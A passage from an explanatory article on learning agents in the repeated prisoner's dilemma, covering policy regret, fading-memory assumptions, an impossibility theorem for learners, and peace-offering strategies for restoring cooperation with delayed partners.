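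A partner that defects for a very long time would take LAFF to stage 5, where LAFF would fail the fairness check and enforce the fair deal. It would earn about 1 point per round, enough to stay in that stage. If the partner then switched to unconditional cooperation, LAFF would cooperate after two cooperative moves. A partner that switched to tit-for-tat instead would first have to cooperate three times in a row. If it cooperated only once or twice, it would copy one of LAFF's punishments and both would end up defecting again.

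### Regret when the partner reacts

The adversarial target is low because LAFF has no information about how such a partner would respond to different behaviour. Ordinary regret does not account for these responses. Against the partner that makes a peace offering in round six and then reciprocates, an agent that always defects has zero regret, even though it loses 186 points over 100 rounds by doing so.

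Policy regret includes this loss. Early versions relied on the assumption that a round's payoff depends only on the learner's last few actions, which is too restrictive for repeated games. Between two tit-for-tat players, for example, a single defection changes every round that follows, even though each player remembers only one round.

Liu and colleagues define repeated policy regret, which compares the learner with other strategies that can react to history and change during the game. They show that a learner can't always keep this regret low without limits on both the comparison strategy and the players' memories. The total change in the comparison strategy over the game must be limited, and neither it nor the opponents can be allowed to respond in arbitrarily different ways to every possible history.

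Limiting players' memory to the last few rounds isn't enough to prevent permanent retaliation, because a player can store information in its own moves. Grim trigger, for example, can be written as a rule that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. After one betrayal, a player following this rule defects forever, because each of its own defections triggers the next.

Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of old events fades exponentially. If two histories have the same last *L* rounds, the probability of any move after one history must be at least 1 − *γ*^(*L*+1) times its probability after the other, where *γ* is below 1. For example, if *γ* is 0.5 and the last three rounds match, the probabilities can differ by only about 6%. The condition also applies when *L* is 0, so it excludes strict tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability 1 after some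 histories and 0 after others. A version of tit-for-tat that makes occasional mistakes can satisfy it.

One of their algorithms minimises an easier form of this regret, measured against changing the learner's strategy in only one round at a time. In a two-player game, its guarantee holds only if *γ* is at most 1/8. By the condition above, even the most responsive partner it covers can cooperate with probability 53% after one history and 47% after another. Defecting is still the best reply to such a partner in the standard prisoner's dilemma, so the guarantee is little help in judging whether cooperation can be restored.

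Another of their algorithms suits delayed opponents better. It assumes that players have a fixed memory length, that they choose every move with at least some minimum probability, and that the opponent's strategy changes little in total. Even an abrupt switch meets the last condition if it happens only once. The theorem therefore covers slightly noisy versions of both delayed opponents, including one that becomes a reciprocator. It measures regret against strategies that can also change at the switch. If cooperating is the best reply to the reformed partner, and enough of the game remains, a learner with low regret must cooperate most of the time after the switch.

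The game may have to be very long, since halving the allowed average shortfall multiplies the required number of rounds by about 16. As written, the algorithm also uses the opponent's full strategy after each round, including what the opponent would have done after other histories. An agent that sees only its partner's moves doesn't have that information. Liu and colleagues report an experiment in which their one-round method led learners to better outcomes in the stag hunt. Cooperation is easier to sustain in that game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator.

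### Why no learner succeeds with every partner

Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility theorem shows why learners need some restriction of this kind. It holds even for partners that are flexible and open-ended, which roughly means that some fixed strategy will bring the partner to cooperate, whatever mistakes the learner has already made. Grim trigger doesn't qualify, because it never cooperates again after a defection. In some games, every learning algorithm has at least one flexible, open-ended partner with which its shortfall from the best fixed strategy grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

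A simple partner, different from the one in their proof, illustrates the difficulty. It defects for 1,000 rounds, then cooperates whenever the agent has cooperated in at least half of all rounds so far. An agent that sensibly defected for those 1,000 rounds must now cooperate for another 1,000 before this partner will cooperate. Until then, the partner looks exactly like a constant defector. If the agent is actually facing a constant defector, it loses 1,000 points by cooperating for all 1,000 rounds. If it cooperates for only 100 rounds, it loses only 100 points but learns nothing about which partner it faces. If it never completes the 1,000 rounds, it may give up 2 points per round for the rest of the game.

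Long histories matter because the longer the agent waits before testing its partner again, the longer the test must be. The agent could have run a short test at the start, but a test in round 2 can't show that the partner will start cooperating in round 1,001.

The proof generalises this argument to cover both passive and active learners. In outline, a learner that stops testing can miss a partner that would have rewarded a lasting change in its behaviour, while one that keeps testing can disrupt cooperation with a partner that needs consistent play. For any learner, we can design a partner that exposes its weakness. That partner may not be one that a computer program could carry out, so the theorem does not rule out success for learners that face only computable partners.

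Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally. A self-interested partner would have little reason to demand 1,000 rounds of unreturned cooperation, because it would also gain from cooperating sooner.

### What a designer has to give up

A designer has to give up the aim of doing nearly as well as possible with every partner. The approaches above give it up in different ways, which affects how they handle an opponent that defects late and one that cooperates late.

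| Approach | Loss after a delayed defector switches | Cooperation with a partner that reciprocates late |
|---|---|---|
| Risk budget | At most the budget when the partner switches, or the cap | Starts if the partner cooperates first or an allowance pays for an offer |
| LAFF | Small on average in a long game, relative to the security level | Likely after three good moves in a row, but not guaranteed |
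| Liu and colleagues' method for slowly changing opponents | Small on average in a long game, relative to the best reply | Reached in a long enough game if cooperation is the best reply |

The budget requires no assumption about the partner, but it guarantees only the security level. For an agent that also needs to recover cooperation, the most useful assumption is probably that the partner's memory fades. The agent then loses the same amount of payoff when testing whether the partner has reformed, however long the bad phase lasted.

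For example, suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat but also makes a peace offering of eight cooperative moves at round 100, then at rounds 200, 400, 800 and so on. Eight moves are enough to restore cooperation with a partner whose trust follows an exponential average with a rate of 0.1. If the partner becomes willing to cooperate after round 100 but waits for the agent to go first, it receives a peace offering before the number of rounds played has doubled.

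In a game of 100,000 rounds, the agent makes ten such offers. If the partner cooperates for the first 50 rounds and then defects for good, the agent loses 1 point in the switch round and 80 more through its offers, a total of less than 0.001 points per round. Compared with mutual defection, the partner gains 320 points from the offers, while continued cooperation would have earned it almost 200,000. But if the partner needs nine cooperative moves in a row instead of eight, all ten offers fail.
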